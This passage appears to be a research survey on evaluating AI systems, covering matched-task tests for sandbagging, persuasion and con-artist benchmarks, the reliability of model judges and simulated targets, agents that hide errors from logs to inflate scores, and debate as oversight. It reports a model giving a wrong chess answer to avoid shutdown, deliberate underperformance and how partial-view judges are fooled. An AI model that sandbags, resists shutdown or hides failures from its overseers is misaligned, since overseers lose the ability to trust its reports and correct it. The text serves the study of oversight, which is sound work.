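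The reply is also weaker for open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance how good the work could be. An overseer who receives a poor result can't easily tell whether the problem was hard or the system held back. Comparing the system's performance on matched tasks can help. Hopkins and colleagues gave a model the same chess position under two different prompts and asked which of two moves led to checkmate. When the prompt described the model as a strong chess program, it chose the right move. When the prompt said that a rating above 1,200 would mean permanent shutdown, it chose the other move and kept that answer when asked to reconsider.

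The position was identical, so its difficulty can't explain the different answers. An evaluator could test research in a similar way, by presenting equally difficult tasks as safety research in one version and as ordinary engineering in the other. If a system completed 30% of the safety tasks and 40% of the engineering tasks, the evaluator would have evidence that it was holding back on safety research, without establishing what it believed during any particular run.

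Matching has its own limits. A single changed answer may be chance, and an average over many tasks doesn't identify which of the poor results came from holding back. A gap also doesn't explain why the system underperformed. The system may have planned to, training may have given it something closer to a habit, or the prompt may have changed what it believed about its own abilities. If the underperformance is covert, the overseer might wrongly conclude that the research idea had failed, whereas after an open refusal the overseer would at least know that the work remained undone.

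## The case for using language models as judges and as targets

Evaluators need judgments on many matched tasks to tell whether a system is deliberately underperforming or did badly by chance, and human judges are slow and expensive. A language model can grade the same work as often as researchers like, with the same instructions every time.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the use of language models as judges, but also collects its supporters' claims. Some researchers argue that GPT-4 costs less than crowd workers, and others that ChatGPT may already do the work better. Models can also stand in for the people being persuaded, which avoids exposing volunteers to scams that could do them real harm. A simulated target also starts every conversation in the same state, while a person remembers earlier sales pitches.

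A model judge should get the answer right, but a simulated target stands in for the public, so it should be wrong about as often as people are, and about the same things. Evidence that models grade essays well therefore doesn't show that they respond to deception as people do.

### How MakeMePay and MakeMeSay work

OpenAI developed two games in which one model tries to manipulate another. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran both in their comparison of automated persuasion tests. Their version of MakeMePay works like this:

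1. The tested model plays a con artist. Another model plays the target, who has $100 and whose instructions make it resistant.
2. The two exchange messages for up to ten turns. The target can pay at any point by writing a tag that contains an amount.
3. After each reply, a simple program looks for the tag. If there is no tag but the target has mentioned a sum of money, another model works out how much it gave.
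4. The game ends when the target pays, withdraws or reaches the tenth turn. The score is the average payment over 250 games.

MakeMeSay tests whether a model can steer a conversation without the other side noticing:

1. The tested model receives a codeword that the target doesn't know.
2. The two talk for 15 rounds, and the tested model tries to get the target to use the word without using it first.
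3. Afterwards the target has to guess the codeword, and a model judge rules on whether it succeeded.
4. The tested model wins if the target said the word first and then failed to identify it. The score is the share of 50 codewords on which it won.

A low score in MakeMeSay can have several causes. *MakeMeSay*, the documentation for an open-source version of the game, reports a trial of 20 games in which GPT-4o won 35%. It failed to get the target to say the word in 30%, broke the rules by saying the word itself in 20%, and made the target suspicious in 15%.

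Neither MakeMePay nor MakeMeSay measures a false acceptance rate. A payment in MakeMePay doesn't show what the target believed, and the target in MakeMeSay loses nothing by saying an ordinary word. Still, persuasion ratings have had consequences for developers. In 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* rated the model "medium" on persuasion, the highest level at which the company would then deploy a model.

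### Nine methods, fifteen models

Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted the two games and seven other published methods to a common set-up and ran them on the same fifteen models, which ranged from small models released in 2023 and 2024 to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-4.1 mini played every simulated target, and GPT-4o was the judge wherever a method needed one. In three of the original methods, the tested model played its own target, so a gullible model could look persuasive. Using the same target for every tested model removed this flaw.

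The last column of the table gives the correlation between each method's ranking and a ranking by general capability, as measured by tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

| Method | What the tested model does | What produces the score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Wins support for a claim about society or politics | Target's own rating | 0.90 |
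| Rationale | Justifies choosing one argument over another | Model judge | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuades a simulated person to eat less meat | Target's questionnaire | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Makes a human-written text more persuasive | Program trained on human ratings | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Gets the target to say a codeword | Word detection and model judge | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talks a resistant target into a harmless request | Model judge | 0.50 |
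| MakeMePay | Cons the target out of money | Payment tag | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Writes misleading evidence for a false answer | Target's answer | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Argues for a wrong answer in a group of three | The other two models' answers | Left out as unreliable |

To compare the methods, the researchers calculated rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 if two methods put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, the formula is

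ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ n(n² − 1)

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Across all pairs of the eight reliable methods, the average was 0.25. With fifteen models, that means a model's rank typically differed by about five places from one method to another. If the orders had been unrelated, the typical difference would have been about six.

Seven models came first on at least one of the nine methods. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The smallest models scored as poor persuaders on most methods, which raised the average correlation between methods to 0.35 for the ten less advanced models. For the five that the researchers class as frontier models, the average was 0.00. Safety rules focus mainly on frontier models, and the choice of method could largely determine which of these looks most dangerous.

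Random noise is an unlikely explanation. The eight methods gave stable scores when the researchers split each method's items in half and compared the halves. Correcting for the remaining noise raised the average only to 0.29. The ninth method, Mislead Debate, was less stable, apparently because the researchers capped message length.

### Ability and willingness to persuade

Part of the disagreement came from models that refused some of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and it and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every game of MakeMePay. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that persuaded nobody. When they excluded refusals and empty replies, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

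That adjustment accounts only for outright refusals. In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. If both are counted as refusals, models refused between 12% and 84% of the time, and those that refused most had the lowest scores.

A score of this kind combines two quantities:

share of targets persuaded = share of tasks attempted × success rate when attempting

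When GPT-5.6 Sol supported the false claim, the target accepted it 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. If its corrections never persuaded the target of the falsehood, its overall score would be about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. A model that declined 12% of the time and persuaded at the median rate would score 0.88 × 0.63, or 55%. That model would look more dangerous, even though GPT-5.6 Sol misleads the target more often when it supports the false claim.

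The 91% may overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, because the model in effect chose which tasks to attempt. If it complied mainly when the falsehoods were less blatant, those falsehoods may also have been easier to believe. Developers can avoid this by testing a model before its final safety training, when it refuses less. Outside researchers usually have only the released model, so their scores reflect both its ability and its willingness to comply.

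A model's willingness to deceive or persuade affects what ordinary users will encounter, while its ability to do so matters more if someone steals the model or removes its safeguards. A low score on MakeMePay offers some reassurance about ordinary use but little evidence about what a stolen or modified model could do.

Even without refusals, a correlation of 0.34 is weak. The methods that test ordinary persuasion correlated moderately with one another (0.56). The three reliable methods that test manipulation (False Claim and the two games) had almost no correlation with one another (0.03) or with the rest (0.06). General capability explains some of this pattern, since it helps on most of the ordinary tasks. With only eight methods, the split is suggestive at best. Dementaviciute and colleagues tried eighteen ways of grouping the methods, and none remained significant after they corrected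 for the number of groupings.

### Does it matter which model is the judge or the target?

The choice of judge does not seem to matter a great deal. When Dementaviciute and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, from a different company, rejudge the outputs GPT-4o had judged, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.97 for Rationale and 0.99 for MakeMeSay, though at only 0.73 for Benign Request.

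The Claude model also served as the target in two methods. The resulting rankings correlated with the originals at 0.77 for Subjective Opinion and 0.83 for Benign Request. Repeating part of the original run gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.72, so changing the target changed the rankings little more than repeating the test did.

Changing the task, by contrast, lowered the average correlation to 0.25. This is good evidence that the task can matter more than the judge, which is a concern for studies that choose a judge carefully but report only one task. The results also support using models for a limited purpose. If two models from different companies rank persuaders almost identically on a task, the ranking isn't just a quirk of one model.

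But the test of the target was narrower than the test of the judge. It covered two methods that don't require manipulation, and it didn't cover either of OpenAI's games. Both targets were also ordinary language models instructed to play a part, so they may have differed from people in the same ways.

### Do simulated targets behave like people?

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental platform called PersuasionTrace. People discussed a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5 and rated their agreement after each of its messages. About half hardly changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a lot early on, then moved part of the way back. A test that records only the first and last ratings would miss that pattern.

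The researchers then replaced the people with three kinds of simulated target. The first was an ordinary language model, and the second was a language model whose prompt also listed related beliefs and how they were connected. The third also used a language model, but its beliefs were stored outside the model in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which, for example, a belief that short videos reduce attention spans might support the belief that social media make people stupid.

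At each turn, a language model split the persuader's message into separate claims. The network raised or lowered the related probabilities based on each claim's relevance and whether it appealed to logic, emotion or authority. A language model then wrote a reply that fitted the new probabilities.

Moore and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the conversations and belief ratings and score how human each target seemed, from 0 to 100.

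| Target | Human-likeness score |
|---|---|
| Real people | 80.0 |
| Bayesian network | 81.3 |
| Ordinary language model | 64.7 |
| Language model told about related beliefs | 64.2 |

GPT-5.4 could clearly tell the ordinary simulators' behaviour from human behaviour. But the Bayesian target's score of 81 is weaker evidence than it would be if people had given the scores. A target could seem human to GPT-5.4 and still change its beliefs for reasons that would not persuade a person. In a more direct test, the researchers started each simulator with the beliefs of real participants and compared its final beliefs with those of people who had started with similar ones. The average errors were 0.143 for the Bayesian target and 0.145 for both others, a difference too small to show which is more accurate.

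The researchers found a more serious fault when they replaced the persuader with a script that repeated one sentence saying the claim was true, or one saying it was false. The script shifted the beliefs of both ordinary simulators more than GPT-5's arguments did, but it shifted the Bayesian target's beliefs less. In a discussion of internet censorship, GPT-5 left an ordinary simulator's belief score at 0.03, while the repeated sentence took it to 0.92. The researchers didn't run this test on people, but few people would change their minds so completely after hearing a bare assertion four times.

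The rankings of persuaders also changed. The script came second out of six against the ordinary simulator, ahead of four frontier models. It came first against the other language model and last against the Bayesian target. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that a second target mostly preserved the rankings, but they replaced one ordinary language model with another, whereas Moore and colleagues changed how the target worked. Agreement between two ordinary simulators therefore isn't good evidence that the ranking would be the same with people as targets.

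MakeMePay may have a similar fault. In Fan and colleagues' AI-literacy experiment, 32.4% of the untrained group agreed to pay. OpenAI had reported a success rate of up to 57% when both parties were models, though the two figures are only loosely comparable.

### Targets that are too rational

Simulators can also be too hard to persuade. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which the persuader wants the target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target lacks four of the nine relevant facts. Learning two of them would lead it to choose the persuader's favourite, but learning all four would lead it to choose another. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and wants, then reveal only the facts that help.

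In one experiment, the target was a program that always chose the proposal that best fit its assigned values, given the information it had. It answered questions truthfully but offered no other information. In later experiments, people replaced the program, first with assigned values and then with their own. The table shows how often persuaders succeeded when they could not see the target's information or values.

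| Target | OpenAI's o3 succeeded | Human persuaders succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% |

When the targets were people, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders, although its small leads could be due to chance. An evaluator who had tested it only on the program would have concluded that it was nearly harmless and much less persuasive than a human.

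The program was hard to persuade partly because it was uncooperative. When two proposals looked equally good, it always stuck to its first choice, whereas the people in the game could go along with the persuader. People also told the persuader what they cared about without waiting for the right question. With assigned values, they never chose worse for themselves than the program would have, and in 19% of games they chose better.

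These figures are rough, because the researchers excluded many games in which a person's opening choice did not match their values. Only 23 games remained in which o3 faced people with their own values and could not see those values. The program's error also depended on the set-up, so no fixed adjustment would make its results match those of people. When o3 could see the target's knowledge and values, it persuaded the program 65% of the time and people with assigned values 66%.

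One reason that simulating people is hard is that they weigh evidence differently from one another. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models act as the court in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Without special instructions, large models changed their minds roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, but many people don't. The researchers therefore gave the models equations that describe common human departures from the rule. In one of them,

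odds of guilt after the evidence = (strength of the evidence)^β × (odds before)^α

The strength of the evidence is how many times likelier it is if the defendant is guilty than if innocent. Bayes' rule gives the starting odds (α) and the new evidence (β) a weight of 1 each. Suppose a juror starts with a 20% belief in guilt (odds of 1 to 4) and hears evidence that is eight times likelier if the defendant is guilty. A Bayesian juror ends at 67%. A juror who gives the new evidence too little weight (β = 0.5) ends at 41%, and one who gives the starting odds too little weight (α = 0.5) ends at 80%.

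Large models could follow such equations from a prompt, while small ones needed extra training. A range of targets like these could show which kinds of people a system misleads. The same targets could also help someone build a better manipulator. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade varied decision-makers, and these models changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on Bayesian ones. The equations describe patterns that psychologists have found in people, but they don't specify how common each pattern is among the users of a particular chatbot.

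### How often model judges agree with people

A model judge has to label behaviour correctly, but it doesn't have to be gullible in the ways humans are. Safety institutes and government offices from several countries tested how well model judges label behaviour in the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Two AI agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud, and others gave the agent a chance to leak private information. Two model judges and human annotators read the full record of each run and decided whether the agent had behaved safely.

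The larger judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, though in Mandarin they were stricter. The judges classed one request, to move money out of stolen accounts, as harmless. In other tasks, the agent started doing something harmful and then paused to ask a question. The humans counted this as a failure, but some of the judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

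Some of these disagreements come from the tasks, since the annotators also disagreed with one another over borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. None of the tasks tested persuasion, so the rates don't carry over directly to judges of manipulation. But fraud and leaks leave fairly plain traces in a record, and there is no obvious reason why subtle manipulation would be easier to label.

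Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave twelve model judges 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages. The judges chose the better answer, or a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The best five agreed with one another (Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) more than with the human annotators (0.28).

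These five judges were wrong on 38% of comparisons on average. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about 0.8% of comparisons (0.38⁵), but they all gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9%. A majority vote therefore did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, matching the human label 68.2% of the time compared with 68.8%. Choosing judges from different companies would not have fixed this, because models from the same family agreed barely more often than models from different families.

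Asking a judge to explain its verdict didn't expose the errors either, because the explanations clearly and consistently supported the wrong answer. When a verdict was wrong, human readers who saw only the explanation identified the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the correct one 2% of the time. Most judges also preferred longer answers more often than the humans did. This bias is worrying in a judge of persuasion because a system could get credit just for arguing at greater length.

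"Wrong" here means different from the label given by the only person who annotated that pair. Without a second annotator, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement is ordinary human variation. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that human labels are often an unreliable standard. They compared three papers that tested model judges against the same set of human ratings of summaries. Only one of them gave the models the definition of fluency that the human raters had used. When a model and a person get different instructions, their disagreement shows little about the model.

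### What a model's verdict can stand for

A conversation with a simulated target is good evidence of what the tested system will do. If the system invents a sick child to get the target's $100, it has shown that it will lie for money under those instructions, whether or not a person would have paid. For this purpose, the target only has to keep the conversation going plausibly. The payment is evidence about the target, and can't be used to estimate how many people would have paid until someone has run the same scenario on people. Even then, the result may hold only for that scenario. Carro and colleagues found that people and models can also respond differently as judges of debates.

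A model judge's verdict can stand in for a human label if people have checked a sample of its work on the same task and in the same language. The sample gives two figures: the share of misleading reports that the judge catches, and the share of honest reports that it wrongly flags. Evaluators can then correct its overall count:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

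Suppose System A clumsily misleads its user in 20% of its reports, and a model judge catches 80% of those cases. System B misleads its user in 40% of its reports, but more subtly, and the judge catches only 30% of those cases. If the judge also flags 5% of the honest reports from each system, it will flag 20% of A's reports and 15% of B's. B will look safer by this measure, although it misleads its user twice as often.

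With the right detection rate for each system, the formula recovers 20% and 40%. If the evaluators check only A's reports and apply A's detection rate to both systems, the formula gives 13% for B. They therefore need to check a sample from every system they want to compare, and to be able to spot the subtle cases that the judge missed.

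## Does a judge fail for lack of information or lack of ability?

A judge can miss a misleading report because it never saw the fact that shows the report to be false, or because it saw the fact but didn't work out what followed. In the drug trial example, a lay reader who hasn't seen the results table can't know that deaths hardly changed. Even with the table, the same reader may not realise that the row labelled "composite endpoint" adds hospital admissions to deaths.

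If a judge lacks information, providing the missing table, log or source document solves the problem, while switching to a cleverer judge usually doesn't. More documents don't help a judge who lacks the ability to follow the ones already there, and they may make the important one harder to find. Training, more time, a set of smaller questions or a critic who points to the flaw may help that judge.

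An evaluator can distinguish a lack of information from a lack of ability by testing the same judge with and without the missing material. Errors that disappear when the judge has the material came from missing information, and the rest came from a lack of ability or from mistakes in the answer key.

### Two cases that look the same

A user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them, though one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave this reply to a model judge three times without the passages, and the judge found nothing wrong each time. When they included the passages, the same judge found the error.

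Now suppose that in another case the passages really are silent about cost, and the assistant gives the same reply, word for word. A judge who sees only the reply has the same input in both cases. If it accepts that reply with probability q, it accepts the true reply with probability q and rejects the false one with probability 1 − q, so

balanced accuracy = ½q + ½(1 − q) = 50%

whatever q is. A more intelligent judge would do no better.

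The general result is the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory:

I(W; V) ≤ I(W; X)

W is what happened, X is everything the judge has to go on, and V is the verdict. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The verdict can't reveal more about what happened than the judge's input does. If the input is the same whatever happened, I(W; X) is zero, and the verdict reveals nothing about what happened.

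Anything the judge already knows counts as part of X. A builder who reads the assistant's reply knows roughly what a second floor costs, but doesn't know what the passages contained. Prior knowledge sometimes helps more. EleutherAI's judges could tell some lies from honest statements even when the replies were identical, because they also saw the questions and could guess which ones the other model was able to answer.

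The inequality sets an upper limit, and a judge may fall well short of it. Christiano's overseer, for example, sees every bit of an attacker's traffic but may understand none of it. But Kumar and colleagues point out that a judge doesn't need everything the system saw, only enough to tell apart the cases that deserve different verdicts.

### Judging from part of the record

Two cases that look alike to the judge can also make bad behaviour look better than good behaviour. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a judge who observes only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the system by averaging over the possibilities:

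G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Here s is what happened and o is the part the judge observed. The sum runs over every course of events s′ that the judge considers possible. G(s′) is the true score of s′, and B(s′ | o) is the probability the judge gives s′ after observing o.

The overestimation error is the amount by which the judge's score exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. Averaging this error over everything that a behaviour π might lead to gives E⁺(π). Lang and colleagues say that π shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference behaviour π_ref, if

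E⁺(π) > E⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref)

In other words, the judge overrates π by more than it overrates the reference, and also gives π the higher score. J_obs is the average score from an evaluator with a partial view, and the reference is normally the behaviour that is actually best. The definition doesn't mention what the system believes or intends, so evaluators can apply it without settling whether the system lied.

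In their example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on a graphics card. The judge reads only the log, and the agent can keep error messages out of it. The scores below are based on a judge that considers a hidden failure and no attempt equally likely when the log mentions only the drivers.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True score | What the log contains | Judge's score |
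|---|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA successfully | 11 | Both successes | 11 |
| Fails and leaves the error in the log | −4 | Drivers, then an error | −4 |
| Fails and hides the error | −5 | Drivers only | −2 |
| Doesn't try to install CUDA | 1 | Drivers only | −2 |

If the installation works half the time, an agent that logs its errors averages ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5, and the judge scores it correctly. An agent that hides its errors averages 3, but the judge gives it an average of ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5, which is 1.5 points too high. The judge therefore prefers the worse agent.

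A more suspicious judge, who thought a short log had more than a 5/6 chance of hiding a failure, would avoid this mistake and prefer the agent that logs its errors. But suspicion also counts against an agent that sensibly decides not to try. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the best choice is to stop after installing the drivers, which has a true score of 1. A judge who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure scores stopping at −4.4 and an attempt with full logging at −2.5, and so prefers an installation that will probably fail.

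Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when an agent gives up real value so that the judge won't underrate it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, the judge's favourite behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both whenever it isn't truly the best one.

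Researchers can also correct for what the judge couldn't see. In four simulated cases, Lang and colleagues built the judge's beliefs into the method that learned from the judge's choices. The method found the best behaviour in three cases, one of them by luck. In the fourth, the judge's choices didn't contain enough information to recover the true scores. The correction also requires knowing exactly what the judge believes, which is harder than recording the error messages.

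### The same judges with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues measured how much model judges depend on seeing the material that a text is supposed to follow, such as a source document or a list of instructions. They gave or withheld this material on seven public benchmarks. One benchmark had 1,100 claims, which people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges on this benchmark were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose list prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17.

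The worst judge with the document had a higher balanced accuracy (0.775) than the best judge without it (0.587). The three judges differed by at most 0.022 under the same conditions, so the document made about nine times as much difference as the choice of judge. However, all three judges are fairly capable models, and the researchers caution that a plateau over such a narrow range doesn't establish a limit for all judges.

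Even with access to the document, the best judge reached only 0.795, and missing information can't explain the remaining shortfall if the document contains what is needed to label the claims. On a separate test of long-document summaries, access to the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. The judge apparently couldn't make use of such a long source, which looks like a lack of ability.

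A judge given a small part of the source found nearly as many errors as it did with the whole source. For 166 answers to questions about retrieved passages, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source. It also raised slightly more false alarms, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36, so the result missed the researchers' preset target. Giving the judge everything except those sentences nearly tripled the false alarms.

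This is encouraging for overseers who can't read a whole log, but someone still has to choose the right tenth of it. In the experiment, neither the judge nor the system under review chose the sentences. A system that selected its own evidence could leave out the sentence that contradicts it.

More material can also make a judge worse. When a judge assessed news summaries with the source article in hand, adding a correct human-written summary lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. The judge seems to have compared each summary with the human-written one and rejected true sentences whose content the human writer had left out. A reference answer did help on questions with a single correct answer.

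### When uninformed feedback makes answers worse

Kumar and colleagues then had language models write answers and revise them using feedback from a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program or answer key determined how many answers were correct. In the table, the figures for instruction following are the share of requirements met, and a faultless report is one derived from the program or answer key.

| Feedback | Instruction following | Question answering | Arithmetic |
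|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| No report, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Faultless report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The uninformed judge's feedback clearly made the models worse at following instructions. After receiving it, they fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 that they had met. When simply told to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. When the uninformed feedback was repeated for three rounds on a subset of answers, the share of requirements met fell in every round, from 85% to 68% overall.

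That judge had seen neither the request nor the requirements, so it had less information than a judge would have in most real deployments. When it saw the request with the requirements removed, its feedback still lowered the result by 8 points. On question answering, the judge saw the question and lacked only the background facts. The answers still got worse, but by about as much as when the model was simply told to revise. The drop on arithmetic could be due to chance.

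The arithmetic results also show that a judge can have the information it needs and still lack the ability to use it. Gemini's feedback didn't improve the solutions even when Gemini could see the problems. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, informed feedback improved the results on all three tasks, by 7.1 points on instruction following, 15.7 on question answering and 5.7 on arithmetic. Like Gemini, Haiku couldn't help without the material, and its uninformed feedback left all three results below their starting points.

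The study's theory held up less well than its measurements. Kumar and colleagues drew on W. Ross Ashby's work on cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves, and wrote 83 testable clauses, each before the runs it applied to. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their targets, and most of the theory's quantitative predictions failed.

Access to information alone is a poor guide to a judge's performance. In one experiment, a judge without the background facts did better when the researchers also removed the question, though they had expected it to do worse. Its balanced accuracy rose by 0.145. The judge flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it didn't. It may have used the question to make its own guess and compared each answer with that. The prompts also differed in wording, so the cause isn't certain.

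The researchers kept their predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't confirm when they wrote them. All three work at the company Hosho. The results on labelled claims and on revision are the easiest to trust, because they rely on existing labels, programs or answer keys. Some other results, including those from the test with a tenth of the source, depend on a language model to decide whether a complaint matched a real error.

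### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Debate could help a judge who lacks either information or ability. A debater can quote a fact the judge hasn't seen, or explain why a fact the judge has seen matters. The early experiments mostly tested the first kind of help.

In the science-fiction experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges who couldn't read the story chose the right answer in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a person. The researchers estimated that readers with the full text would score about 92.5%. Debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average, and consultants revealed 5.8%. Debate judges did better despite seeing less of the text, probably because an opponent could supply the passage that a dishonest consultant would have left out. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant.

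The judges in debates also made mistakes that more evidence might not have prevented. In 38% of the debates they judged incorrectly, they overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater. In a quarter of them, they stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other's claims. So although the experiment was built around missing information, it also partly measured the judges' attention and judgment.

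*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters and consultants on similar questions. Human judges were right 60% of the time from the question alone, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. Readers with the full text had scored 89% in an earlier study, so judges who saw a debate did almost as well as readers who had the text. Model judges did worse than humans after a debate, scoring 76%, although they scored 92.5% with the text.

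These judges had no reason to favour either answer at the start. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers COVID-19, a subject on which people already have opinions. Among judges with mainstream views, 22.9% went from a correct judgment to a wrong one after a consultancy, compared with 8.6% after a debate. Sceptical judges showed similar patterns under both procedures. This suggests that hearing an opponent can protect a correct belief, but not for every audience.

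### Debates with nothing hidden

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks. Only three involved an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same material as the debaters but was usually a weaker model.

Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate clearly improved on letting the judge answer alone, though by less than giving the judge the article would have. On the other tasks, it improved on the judge alone only a little or not at all. Much of the earlier gains therefore seems to have come from debaters passing on facts. Kenton and colleagues suggest the results may also have been weak because their judges'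 training had prepared them to answer questions, not to assess debates.

A pure ability gap has been harder to create with human judges. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt in which people with no programming experience had to decide what a piece of code would output, with help from debating models. The judges could see the code but lacked the training to follow it. The researchers dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were too poor at arguing for wrong answers to easy questions.

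All of these experiments used models that are now long out of date. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested the ability gap with newer model judges and reported mostly negative results for debate on programming tasks and visual puzzles. The debaters chose their own answers, and GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini while Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one. Giving the judge just the proposed answers, with no arguments, worked as well or better in nearly every condition.

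The arguments did the most harm when both debaters were wrong. On the programming tasks, GPT-5-nano correctly rejected both solutions in 62% of such cases after two separate consultancies, but in only 11% after a debate. The judge seems to have assumed that one of two confident opponents must be right. Elasky and Nakasako concluded that the judge was limited by its ability, not by a shortage of information.

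Their next paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026, with Naman Goyal), gives a more favourable result. One model proposes a solution, a critic decides whether to agree with it, and the judge sees the problem, the solution and the criticism. The researchers score the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

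| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
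| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the three successful pairings, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings, and the gain for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt.

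One round of criticism was enough, since later rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same benefit, so the gain there didn't come just from giving the judge more to read.

A later update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), complicates the explanation. It added mathematics problems and found that debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task, but that judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it wasn't. Some of the drop may reflect harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly approving the critic's verdict. If so, debate gave the judge a more able adviser without making the judge more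 able, and the result depends on whether that adviser is honest.

Consultancy was also a weak baseline in some of these tests. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposed solution, 0.746 with a debate and 0.682 with a full consultancy. Debate beat consultancy there only because the one-sided defence lowered the judge's score.

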